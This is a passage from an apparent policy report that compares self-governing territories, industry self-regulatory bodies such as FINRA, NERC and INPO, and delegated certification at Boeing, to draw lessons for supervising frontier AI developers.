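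Critics, including the Hong Kong Bar Association, questioned whether Beijing could enact the security law itself, since Article 23 had given that task to Hong Kong. Beijing replied that national security is always the central government's responsibility, and that Hong Kong had failed to pass the required law for 23 years. The second argument is a serious one, because the Basic Law didn't say what would happen if Hong Kong never legislated. A state that tells companies to write their own safety rules likewise needs to say what happens if they never do. No independent body could decide between the two readings of the Basic Law, and in 2021 the Court of Final Appeal held that it had no power to review whether the security law was consistent with it.

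Hong Kong's written list therefore protected its autonomy less than Scotland's did, although Hong Kong's list reserved fewer matters to the central government. The Standing Committee is part of the legislature that made the security law, so Beijing could also decide what "outside the limits of autonomy" meant.

### Reedy Creek, a district that its largest landowner ran

Reedy Creek is the closest of these cases to a company that makes its own safety decisions. In the 1960s Disney bought a large area of swamp and pasture near Orlando, where the two local counties provided few roads or drains. It wanted to build a theme park and, beside it, an experimental city for about 20,000 people. In 1967 the Florida legislature created the Reedy Creek Improvement District, which covered about forty square miles. Disney never built the city, but the district kept the powers of a local government.

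D23, Disney's fan club, says in *Reedy Creek Improvement District* that the district had "most of the powers of a county". It had its own building code, supervised construction and ran the fire department. It could also levy taxes and build an airport or a nuclear power plant, according to Fox 7 Austin's *The Reedy Creek Improvement Act*. The landowners, mainly Disney, paid for the services.

The landowners also elected the district's five supervisors, with one vote for each acre. Since Disney owned most of the acres, it effectively appointed the officials who approved its buildings. Disney had its own reason to be careful, because a hotel fire would have badly damaged its business, and the quarrel that ended the arrangement did not start with an unsafe building. Still, nobody outside the company's influence was responsible for checking the plans.

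The 1967 Act went further than most grants of local power. It made the board's authority over zoning and building codes "exclusive of any law now or hereafter enacted", as the Florida Attorney General noted in a 1970s opinion. The district was then planning EPCOT, its second theme park, and wanted to know whether a newer state law on very large developments applied. The Attorney General concluded that it did not, unless a court or the legislature declared otherwise.

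The clause could not protect Disney from a determined legislature, because one legislature cannot normally stop a later one from changing an ordinary statute. But it exempted the district from new state rules on these subjects unless the legislature chose to include it, and for decades the legislature left the district's main powers alone. In 2014 a planned community called Babcock Ranch claimed powers "virtually indistinguishable" from Reedy Creek's, and the Lee County Electric Cooperative (2014) put both statutes before the state's utility regulator to dispute the claim.

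Kochan (2023), in *Governance Analysis of Reedy Creek Improvement Act*, called the result a "dangerous relaxation" of the normal limits on government power. He wrote as an expert for the board that replaced Disney's while the new board was in court against the company, so his report is advocacy as well as scholarship. But his complaint about the structure is hard to dismiss, because the legislature had put a public regulator under the control of the firm it regulated and had kept no power to review particular decisions.

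### How Florida took the district back

In March 2022 Disney criticised a Florida law, unrelated to the district, that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. The governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked the company, and in April the legislature voted to dissolve the district from June 2023.

Dissolving the district turned out to be difficult because it owed about $1 billion to bondholders, and the state had promised in 1967 not to reduce the district's powers while such debts remained. If the district were dissolved, the debts might fall on taxpayers in the two counties, and the counties would also have to provide its fire service and roads.

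The legislature therefore kept the district and changed who ran it. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2023-5* (2023) renamed the district, revised its powers, preserved its ability to raise money for existing obligations, and gave the governor the power to appoint all five supervisors. A state that wanted to end a developer's control over its own safety rules might also use this method, since it could replace the decision-makers without shutting down a service that many others rely on.

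Disney had prepared for the change. On 8 February 2023, while the bill was going through the legislature, the outgoing board signed agreements that secured the company's development rights for thirty years and limited what the new board could do with the district's property. One set of restrictions was to last forever or, if a court rejected that term, until 21 years after the death of the last living descendant of King Charles III. The new supervisors found in March that they had much less power than the legislature had intended to give them. Disney said the outgoing board had signed the agreements in public meetings and within its existing authority. A law that withdraws delegated power should probably freeze that power on the day the proposal is published, because the holder may otherwise give it away before the law takes effect.

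In April the new board declared the agreements void, and Disney sued in federal court, claiming the state had punished it for its speech. The board then sued Disney in state court. In May the legislature passed another law to cancel the agreements, and it also put the district's monorail, which Disney had inspected itself, under state inspection. State inspection may well have been a sensible safety measure, but the timing made it look like part of the dispute.

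In January 2024 a federal judge dismissed Disney's case, reasoning in part that a company could not overturn a law that was valid on its face by showing that legislators had passed it for a bad motive. The Scottish judge, by contrast, had been willing to consider whether a policy disagreement lay behind the veto. Disney appealed, but the two sides settled the state litigation in March. Disney accepted that the February agreements were void and put its appeal on hold. In June the two sides signed a new fifteen-year development agreement, under which Disney could add a fifth major theme park and planned to invest up to $17 billion. Disney then dropped its appeal, so no higher court decided whether a state may withdraw self-government to punish a company's speech.

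Disney lost control of the board but still got long-term permission to build. The state gained supervisors who did not owe their seats to the company, but the governor who appointed them had just fought it, and such a regulator may be no more independent than the old one. The same danger would arise if the US government used its powers over AI developers to settle political scores.

Florida also had very few options between leaving the district alone and rewriting its constitution. It had no power like section 35, with a deadline and a duty to give reasons, to stop a single bad building decision in an ordinary year. Such a power might have gone unused for decades, as Scotland's did, but it would have given officials a reason to read the plans.

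### New company cities

Reedy Creek has had several would-be successors. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Innovation Zones" that the governor of Nevada proposed in 2021. A technology company that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion could have set its own taxes and formed its own school districts and courts. The governor soon dropped the plan after public opposition.

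In Texas, the rocket company SpaceX has had more success creating a town, Starbase, around its launch site. Voters there, most of them connected with the company, approved the town by 212 to 6 in May 2025. According to Atal and colleagues, documents promoting Starbase noted that a company town could appoint its own environmental regulators and shield the company from lawsuits by people who live elsewhere. Those people are the most likely to object to the company's pollution.

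Withdrawing delegated powers can be expensive. In 2022 the Honduran congress repealed the law behind special zones in which private investors wrote much of the regulation. The company that runs one of them, Próspera, responded with a claim for about $10.8 billion under a trade agreement. Florida's promise to bondholders had a similar effect on a smaller scale. A government that delegates safety decisions needs to check what else it is promising, because investors can rely on those promises after voters have changed their minds.

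### People who have no vote

The most important difference between AI developers and self-governing territories is that people exposed to a developer's product have no vote in the company, whereas a territory's residents may be able to vote out those who govern it.

Scotland fits this contrast best. Its voters choose the Scottish Parliament and also elect some of the members at Westminster, and the minister who holds the veto must answer to those members. Hong Kong's voters never chose their whole legislature. In princely India, 30 of the 108 leading states had legislative councils, most of which could only advise. The Indian States Committee refused to hear people who claimed to represent the princes' subjects and accepted only written statements from them. At Reedy Creek, landowners voted by acreage, while the millions of visitors who relied on the district's building code had no vote.

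An AI developer is in an even weaker position than Disney, because Disney's visitors chose to enter the park, whereas the patients of a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Much of the case for leaving the Scottish Parliament alone is that voters elected it, and the public does not elect a developer's board. A developer's knowledge, speed and legal rights are good reasons to let it take some decisions, but they do not give it a mandate to decide how much danger other people should accept. A government therefore needs less justification to overrule a developer than to overrule an elected parliament. That government may still lack a mandate from many of the people at risk, because a model released in one country can harm people in others, who cannot vote for the government that supervises the developer.

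## Industry bodies that regulate their members, with and without a supervising agency, 1936 to 2026

American brokers, power companies and nuclear operators belong to private bodies that write rules for their members and check whether members follow them. Such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organization (SRO) when its industry pays for it and a government agency supervises it. Congress has set up SROs for brokers, futures trading, the electric grid and horse racing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says Congress does this when an industry is too technical and fast-moving for an ordinary agency. Several plans from 2026 would create an SRO for frontier AI, and the AI industry is planning its own standards authority.

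A self-regulatory organization (SRO) knows its industry better than an agency does, but it relies on that industry for money and staff. How well it works seems to depend largely on what its supervising agency can do. American courts have set a minimum for how much control that agency must have.

### How FINRA makes a rule and punishes a member

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates more than 3,000 American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Brokers could once choose whether to join such a body, but membership became compulsory in 1983, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's account of the lawsuits against FINRA. FINRA is now the only registered association of its kind, so a firm it expels has to leave the business.

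Members fund FINRA through fees on their revenue, trading and registered staff, and Congress doesn't vote on its budget. Its board has ten industry governors and twelve public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms so that the biggest firms can't take them all.

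FINRA's staff usually draft a new rule with advice from committees of members. After the board approves it, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, which can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. Once a rule is in force, members must follow it as they would a law.

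By statute, the SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules on its own initiative. Thomas notes that it rarely edits them, perhaps because FINRA drafts its rules with the SEC's views in mind.

Penalties take longer. In 2019 FINRA filed a complaint against Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, for charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A FINRA hearing panel ruled against the firm in March 2022 and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine appealed to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which upheld some of the findings and expelled the firm. A member that loses there can appeal to the SEC, which reviews the evidence afresh and may reduce or cancel a penalty but not increase it. The member can then appeal the SEC's decision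 to a federal appeals court.

The SEC sometimes overrules the private bodies it supervises. Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban* describes a case in which the SEC cancelled a fine that the country's largest clearing agency had imposed on a broker, but agreed that the agency could refuse to serve the broker. But an appeal can take years. In October 2026 a defunct brokerage complained to an appeals court about how long the SEC had taken to review penalties that the New York Stock Exchange had imposed in 2013. The judges seemed unmoved, according to *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026). An AI developer appealing against a blocked release could not wait a tenth as long, because its model would be obsolete.

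### NERC, whose supervisor cannot write a standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the high-voltage grid. The industry founded it in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States, and for nearly forty years its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Investigators found that the companies where it began had broken several NERC standards. Two years later Congress made the standards compulsory and placed the body that writes them under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

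FERC has less power over NERC than the SEC has over FINRA. It can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter, but it cannot write one itself. Thomas points out that FERC cannot impose any consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. Most proposals also need two-thirds of a weighted industry vote, so the companies that would pay for a standard can delay it.

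FERC has still used this weaker power to shape the standards. In 2008 it approved NERC's first compulsory cybersecurity standards but told NERC to remove wording that let companies use "reasonable business judgment" in applying them, or accept a risk instead of addressing it. That wording would have let each utility decide how much danger the rest of the grid should bear. In April 2013 someone fired a rifle at a California substation and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline.

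Preparation for cold weather took much longer. A freeze in February 2011 shut down power stations in Texas and the south-west. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended better winter preparations, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. FERC approved the first compulsory cold-weather standards in August 2021, six months after another freeze had cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas. The limits on FERC's power explain only part of the delay, since it could have set a deadline in 2011, as it did three years later. Still, FERC could not write the rule itself, so it lacked a threat that supervisors with that power can use when an industry delays.

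### Why nuclear operators obeyed INPO

Utilities had broken NERC's voluntary standards, but another voluntary body from the same industry did better. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, and later that year the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, already licensed and inspected their plants. INPO concentrated on how people ran them. It sent teams that included staff from other utilities to observe each plant in operation, and it graded the plant.

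INPO could not fine a utility or close a reactor. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book based largely on interviews within the industry, Joseph Rees explained why INPO's members obeyed it anyway. Part of his answer was that everyone in the industry believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, so a well-run utility had a strong interest in how the worst-run one operated.

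INPO also used embarrassment effectively. At a yearly meeting, its president showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, so those with poor plants were embarrassed in front of their colleagues. INPO kept the grades from the public, which probably made plant staff more candid with its teams but left people who lived beside a badly graded plant unaware of the grade. Utilities also had a financial reason to belong, because their mutual insurer required INPO membership.

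Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of this pressure. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its managers changed little. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had to change, and the top executives left the following year. Executives could ignore their peers for a long time, but not after the government had closed their plant. Rees treats the NRC as an essential part of INPO's strength.

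Emergency shutdowns of American reactors fell steeply during the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, which cost them revenue.

It is also unclear how well INPO's method would work in other industries. In its early years the utilities mostly sold power in separate territories and lost little by teaching one another. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which recommended a similar body for offshore drilling in 2011, noted that oil companies compete and would be more reluctant to share what they know. AI developers compete even more directly. A disaster caused by one developer's model might bring restrictions on them all, but it might also send that developer's customers to its rivals. Developers therefore have less at stake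 in one another's safety than the utilities had.

### Responsible Care and the absence of an enforcer

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and the accident damaged the chemical industry's reputation as Three Mile Island had damaged that of nuclear power. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling dangerous processes. In the programme's first decade, companies assessed their own progress. No agency supervised the codes, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that neglected them.

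Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical facilities, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports required by the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the total expected for a facility of its size in the same line of business. They then tested whether members cleaned up faster than non-members, after allowing for other differences between the companies.

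Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, and there was evidence that members then improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it. The study was observational, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture. But if Responsible Care had cut pollution substantially, some sign of it should have appeared in a sample of this size.

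In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. However, in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents at a plant by roughly two-thirds.

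These findings are consistent if companies follow a voluntary code where it also protects them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers under a voluntary code might likewise guard their models well against theft, which would badly hurt their own business, but take less care to prevent misuse that mainly hurts strangers. This is a guess from another industry, but it suggests that a developer's good record on dangers to itself shouldn't reassure anyone about dangers to others.

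### FINRA's record and its critics

FINRA has the inspectors and penalties that Responsible Care lacked, but it still missed one of the largest frauds of its time. Allen Stanford's financial group sold about $7 billion of worthless certificates of deposit before it collapsed in February 2009. A committee of FINRA's board found that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 and had failed to pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell within their jurisdiction. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, also failed to stop the fraud, although its inspector general reported in 2010 that SEC examiners had suspected a Ponzi scheme as early as 1997.

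FINRA has been lenient with individuals in another way. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs after an offence, but 44 per cent of those found work at another firm in the industry within a year. To its credit, FINRA publishes the records that made the study possible, and it has since imposed extra obligations on firms that employ many past offenders. The study did not compare FINRA with a purely public regulator, so it cannot show that the SEC alone would have done better.

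One group of critics thinks the industry has too much influence over FINRA. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the issuers whose securities they rated. FINRA has more public governors than industry governors, but counting seats would not reveal "composition drift", a worry that Nguyen and colleagues report. Public governors could acquire new conflicts of interest, and the board could gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

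Many brokers complain that FINRA is too powerful and answers to nobody. In April 2026 two firms, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, sued it after it filed a disciplinary complaint against them. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary, they allege that before filing the complaint FINRA told the Nasdaq exchange not to approve share offerings that Boustead was underwriting, and that once the complaint was public, the company that cleared Sutter's trades dropped it as a client. The allegations point to a real problem. If a self-regulatory body announced that it was investigating an AI developer for hiding test results, customers might leave long before any hearing.

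### The limits on giving public power to private bodies

In 1935 Congress let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with the representatives of more than half its miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Their agreement bound competitors who had refused to sign. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave the power to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business.

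Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which made the decision. Courts still rely on both cases for this point, and together they explain why the industry may draft a rule in an SRO but the government has to adopt it.

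A horse-racing law has since tested how much control the government must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that makes and enforces national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional because the FTC could review the authority's rules but not its policy judgments. In 2022 Congress gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or modify the rules. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* notes that a rule remains binding until the FTC chooses to use that power.

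The change satisfied the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, because the FTC now had the final say. The Fifth Circuit accepted it for rule-making but not for enforcement, because the racing authority could still issue subpoenas, conduct searches, and suspend or fine people without enough federal control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider in light of a newer ruling on delegation. D'Angelo (2026), in *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025 and that the Fifth struck down the enforcement powers for a third time on 11 June 2026. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had not yet ruled again.

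The State of Oklahoma's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. When the racing authority responded on 28 August, the Court had not decided whether to take the case. The authority continued to regulate racing in most of the country, though an injunction stops it from enforcing its rules in Louisiana. Some of those it regulates have also complained to its supervisor, the FTC. In September Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the agency to examine the authority's governance, transparency and technology controls, according to Tupikova's *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (2026).

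Alpine Securities raised the same question about FINRA. In April 2023, while Alpine's appeal within FINRA was still pending, FINRA began a second, faster proceeding to expel it. FINRA had concluded that the firm had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees. An expulsion in this proceeding would have taken effect immediately, before the SEC could review it. Alpine argued that if FINRA was private, Congress had unlawfully given it too much power with too little oversight, and that if it was part of the government, nobody had appointed its hearing officers in the way the Constitution requires.

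In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow win, holding that immediate expulsion was probably unconstitutional and barring FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The majority suggested that FINRA might face more difficulty when it enforces federal law than when it enforces only its own rules. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that one judge would have gone further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings and gets involved only on appeal.

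The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that an expedited expulsion must wait for SEC review. In April 2026 a trial judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She found FINRA lawful because it was a private body "subordinate to the SEC". She also held that Alpine's claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). FINRA keeps nearly all its powers for now.

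The right to a jury trial may cause FINRA more trouble. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC itself must go before a jury to obtain civil penalties for fraud. Eric Smith, who owned a brokerage but never registered with FINRA, used that ruling to challenge the lifetime ban FINRA had imposed on him. The Sixth Circuit rejected his challenge in 2026 because he had not first raised it with the SEC, but added that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. One of its judges noted that FINRA defends its private hearings by pointing to a long tradition of brokers regulating themselves. Membership was voluntary in that tradition but has been compulsory since 1983. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court in October 2026 to consider FINRA's in-house fines.

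These judges disagree mainly about timing. Nearly all accept that a private body may propose a rule for an agency to approve, but they differ over whether it may investigate and punish on its own if an agency can correct its decisions afterwards. Later review may be enough for a fine, which the body can repay, but it does much less for a company that has already lost its customers. An AI body that could halt a release before any official had considered the matter would be legally vulnerable for the same reason as FINRA's fast expulsions, even though speed would be one of the main reasons for having it.

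The European Union's own limit on delegating power dates from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and the European Court of Justice annulled it. The court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could strictly review, not discretion wide enough to amount to making policy. In 2014 the same court upheld the power of the EU's public securities agency to restrict certain trades in an emergency, because the legislation set precise conditions for doing so. Under *Meroni*, a private European body could probably test AI models against criteria set in law, but it could hardly decide how much risk the public should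 accept.

### Supervising agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Under both coal cases, and the later ones that follow them, supervision by an agency makes private regulation legitimate. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court gave the president more control over such agencies. A 1935 decision had let Congress bar presidents from dismissing the heads of multi-member commissions without a cause such as neglect of duty. After President Trump removed an FTC commissioner, six of the nine justices voted to overrule that decision. They reasoned that an agency which issues binding rules, decides cases and sues people is using the president's executive power, so the president must be free to dismiss those who run it.

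The ruling directly covers only the FTC, which supervises the horse-racing authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at other commissions, including FERC, as on "precarious legal footing". The SEC's statute never expressly protected its members from removal, though courts had long assumed they were protected. The main exception is the Federal Reserve. In a separate ruling on the same day, its governors kept their protection because of the central bank's distinct history. The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

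Thomas concludes that an SRO's independence must now come from its own non-profit board, whose members a president cannot dismiss. This is a good argument for SROs, but the rules on private delegation weaken it. To survive in court, an SRO needs a supervising agency with real power over its rules and penalties, and after *Slaughter* a president can replace that agency's leaders at will. An administration that wanted to help one company or punish another could leave the SRO's board alone and use the agency's power to reject rules and hear appeals. The board isn't secure either. Boustead and Sutter argue that FINRA's hearing officers hold executive power and that their insulation from presidential removal is unconstitutional. If courts accept that, the reasoning in *Slaughter* could also apply to officials within the SRO.

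Congress can still limit a president's control over a supervising agency in some ways. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a quorum, which would let the Senate stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members, or a supermajority vote, which would usually need the consent of a commissioner from the other party. It warns that such rules might slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. For an agency that may have days to decide whether to halt a dangerous model, failing to act in time could be worse than political control.

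## Regulators that let a single firm check itself: chemical plants, aircraft and banks, 1982 to 2026

FINRA's inspectors do not work for the brokers they inspect, but in some other industries the state leaves much of the checking to the firm's own employees. American chemical plants write their own accident-prevention plans, Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing aircraft on the government's behalf, and large banks calculate how much capital they need. An AI developer that tests its own models under its own safety framework is in a similar position, so it matters how these arrangements worked and what regulators did when they failed.

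### Braithwaite's proposal and the ladder of sanctions

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that the government require each company to write safety rules suited to its circumstances. Citizens' groups could comment on the rules before an agency approved them or sent them back as too weak. The company would pay for an internal inspection unit, and government inspectors would mainly check that the unit was independent and tough, for instance by counting how many violators the company had disciplined. Breaking an approved rule would be punishable by law.

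Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, based much of his case on interviews in large companies, many of them drug makers. At one Australian drug plant, one government inspector visited for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. The parent company usually sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week. At another company, a quality manager feared that laboratory staff were recording weak samples as full-strength, so he planted weak samples to see whether they would notice, a test that a government inspector had no legal power to run.

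However, a company that can find its own violations may not want to. Braithwaite expected companies with voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost them money, and some that cost them nothing, but to ignore most recommendations with a lasting cost. He proposed requiring the head of compliance to tell the agency whenever management overruled the inspection unit, and making it a crime not to. The agency could then concentrate on companies that often ignored their own inspectors.

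He also thought company rules could change faster than general ones. If researchers discovered a new industrial carcinogen, every company would immediately have to write a rule against it. Firms willing to act could follow their new rules while the agency argued with the rest. The agency could also let one firm replace an old test with a better method without worrying that every other firm would demand the same exemption.

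The agency still needs a way to tell strict rules from lax ones. In coal mining, Braithwaite suggested comparing companies' injury rates. One large producer had 21 lost-workday cases for every 200,000 hours worked underground and another had 3, while five of the twenty largest stayed below 6. The agency could refuse any rules that it did not expect to bring a company's rate below 6. This works because mining injuries are frequent enough to make the comparison meaningful. An agency approving a developer's rules against biological weapons would have no such rates to compare.

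Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of the proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which set out a ladder of sanctions. A regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom, because firms would know that the regulator could go higher. The ladder is weakest at the top. A regulator can close one of many small firms, but Boeing knows that it would be hard to close because it is the only US maker of large passenger jets. A government that relies on a developer's models for its own work might find it just as hard to carry out its final threat.

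### When a state should regulate management

American regulators were already using parts of this idea. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compared three ways of controlling a firm. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter. It can set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and let the firm choose how to meet it. Or it can require the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to manage them, which the paper calls management-based regulation.

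They argue that prescribing technology works well when firms are similar and their methods change slowly, because one good solution will suit nearly all of them. Requiring a result works well when the regulator can measure it cheaply. When firms differ or their methods change quickly, and results are hard to measure, both approaches become expensive and the case for regulating management is strongest. Frontier AI seems to fit this description, since models change within months and nobody can observe the yearly rate of catastrophes that have not happened.

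Congress took this approach to chemical plants in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act after the Bhopal disaster and a series of dangerous accidents in the United States. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe the steps it required of plant managers: list the hazardous chemicals on the site, work out how a catastrophe could happen, then write and carry out a plan to prevent one. A parallel rule to protect workers requires an audit every three years. Environmental inspectors may arrive unannounced to check whether a plant has a proper plan and follows it.

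Regulators don't always approve a firm's safety plan in advance. An American meat processor must identify where contamination could enter its production line, set limits for each point and keep records, but it can start without having its plan approved. Inspectors can later find it in violation if the plan was inadequate. Skipping approval saves time and keeps the regulator from sharing responsibility for a bad plan.

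Under this theory, management-based regulation is most attractive where the regulator cannot easily measure results, which is also where it is hardest to tell whether a firm's plan is working. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that firms may not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public's interest seriously. A regulator may learn little from a complete, well-organised plan about the danger the plan is supposed to control.

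### Toxic releases under planning laws

Pollution offers a better test than rare accidents, because many plants report their toxic releases every year. In 1989 Massachusetts passed a planning law that industry had negotiated as a milder alternative to bans on many toxic chemicals, which campaigners were close to winning. Companies had to track the chemicals in their plants, write a plan for using less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. They did not have to follow the plan, and the public could not read it.

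Thirteen other states adopted similar laws. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states as a natural experiment. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those under the laws with changes elsewhere. Plants under planning laws reduced their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report an estimate from her related work that facilities under the laws cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities did.

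Coglianese and Lazer offer an explanation for how a law that requires a company to write a plan, but not to follow it, could still change what the company does. A company may not look for a cheaper and cleaner process if it expects the search to cost more than it would save. Once the law forces it to search, it has good reason to use what it finds. If this is right, planning laws will produce the improvements that pay for themselves and few of the others. Participants at a Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised similarly doubted that planning alone would bring about the costly investments they thought the largest environmental gains would need.

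A later study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, used data on nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years to estimate that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent. It also found that plants responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

All these studies depend on what companies report. Plants need not report a chemical below a certain quantity, so a plant that falls just below that limit seems to have stopped polluting. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) found that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Bennear's comparison with other states should remove some of the error, because the federal reporting limits apply everywhere. It would not remove any error that the planning laws themselves caused, for instance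 by encouraging plants to drop below a limit.

Despite these doubts, the evidence for the planning laws is more favourable than the evidence for the voluntary Responsible Care programme. The laws had legal force and, at least in Massachusetts, there had been a recent threat of something worse. But when Coglianese and Nash reviewed four studies of management-based programmes, including Bennear's, they found effects ranging from clearly positive to none. In one federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began.

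### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so Congress lets it delegate the work. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer, who reported to the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, under which the manufacturer chooses the employees and they report to its own managers. Boeing joined in 2009. About 1,500 of its employees came to act for the FAA, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

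A manufacturer divides a new design into certification plans, each listing the rules that apply and how the company will prove it meets them. The FAA can keep a plan for itself or let the company's designated employees approve the evidence. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX by November 2016. The FAA approved the first model, the twelfth derivative of a 1960s aircraft, on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

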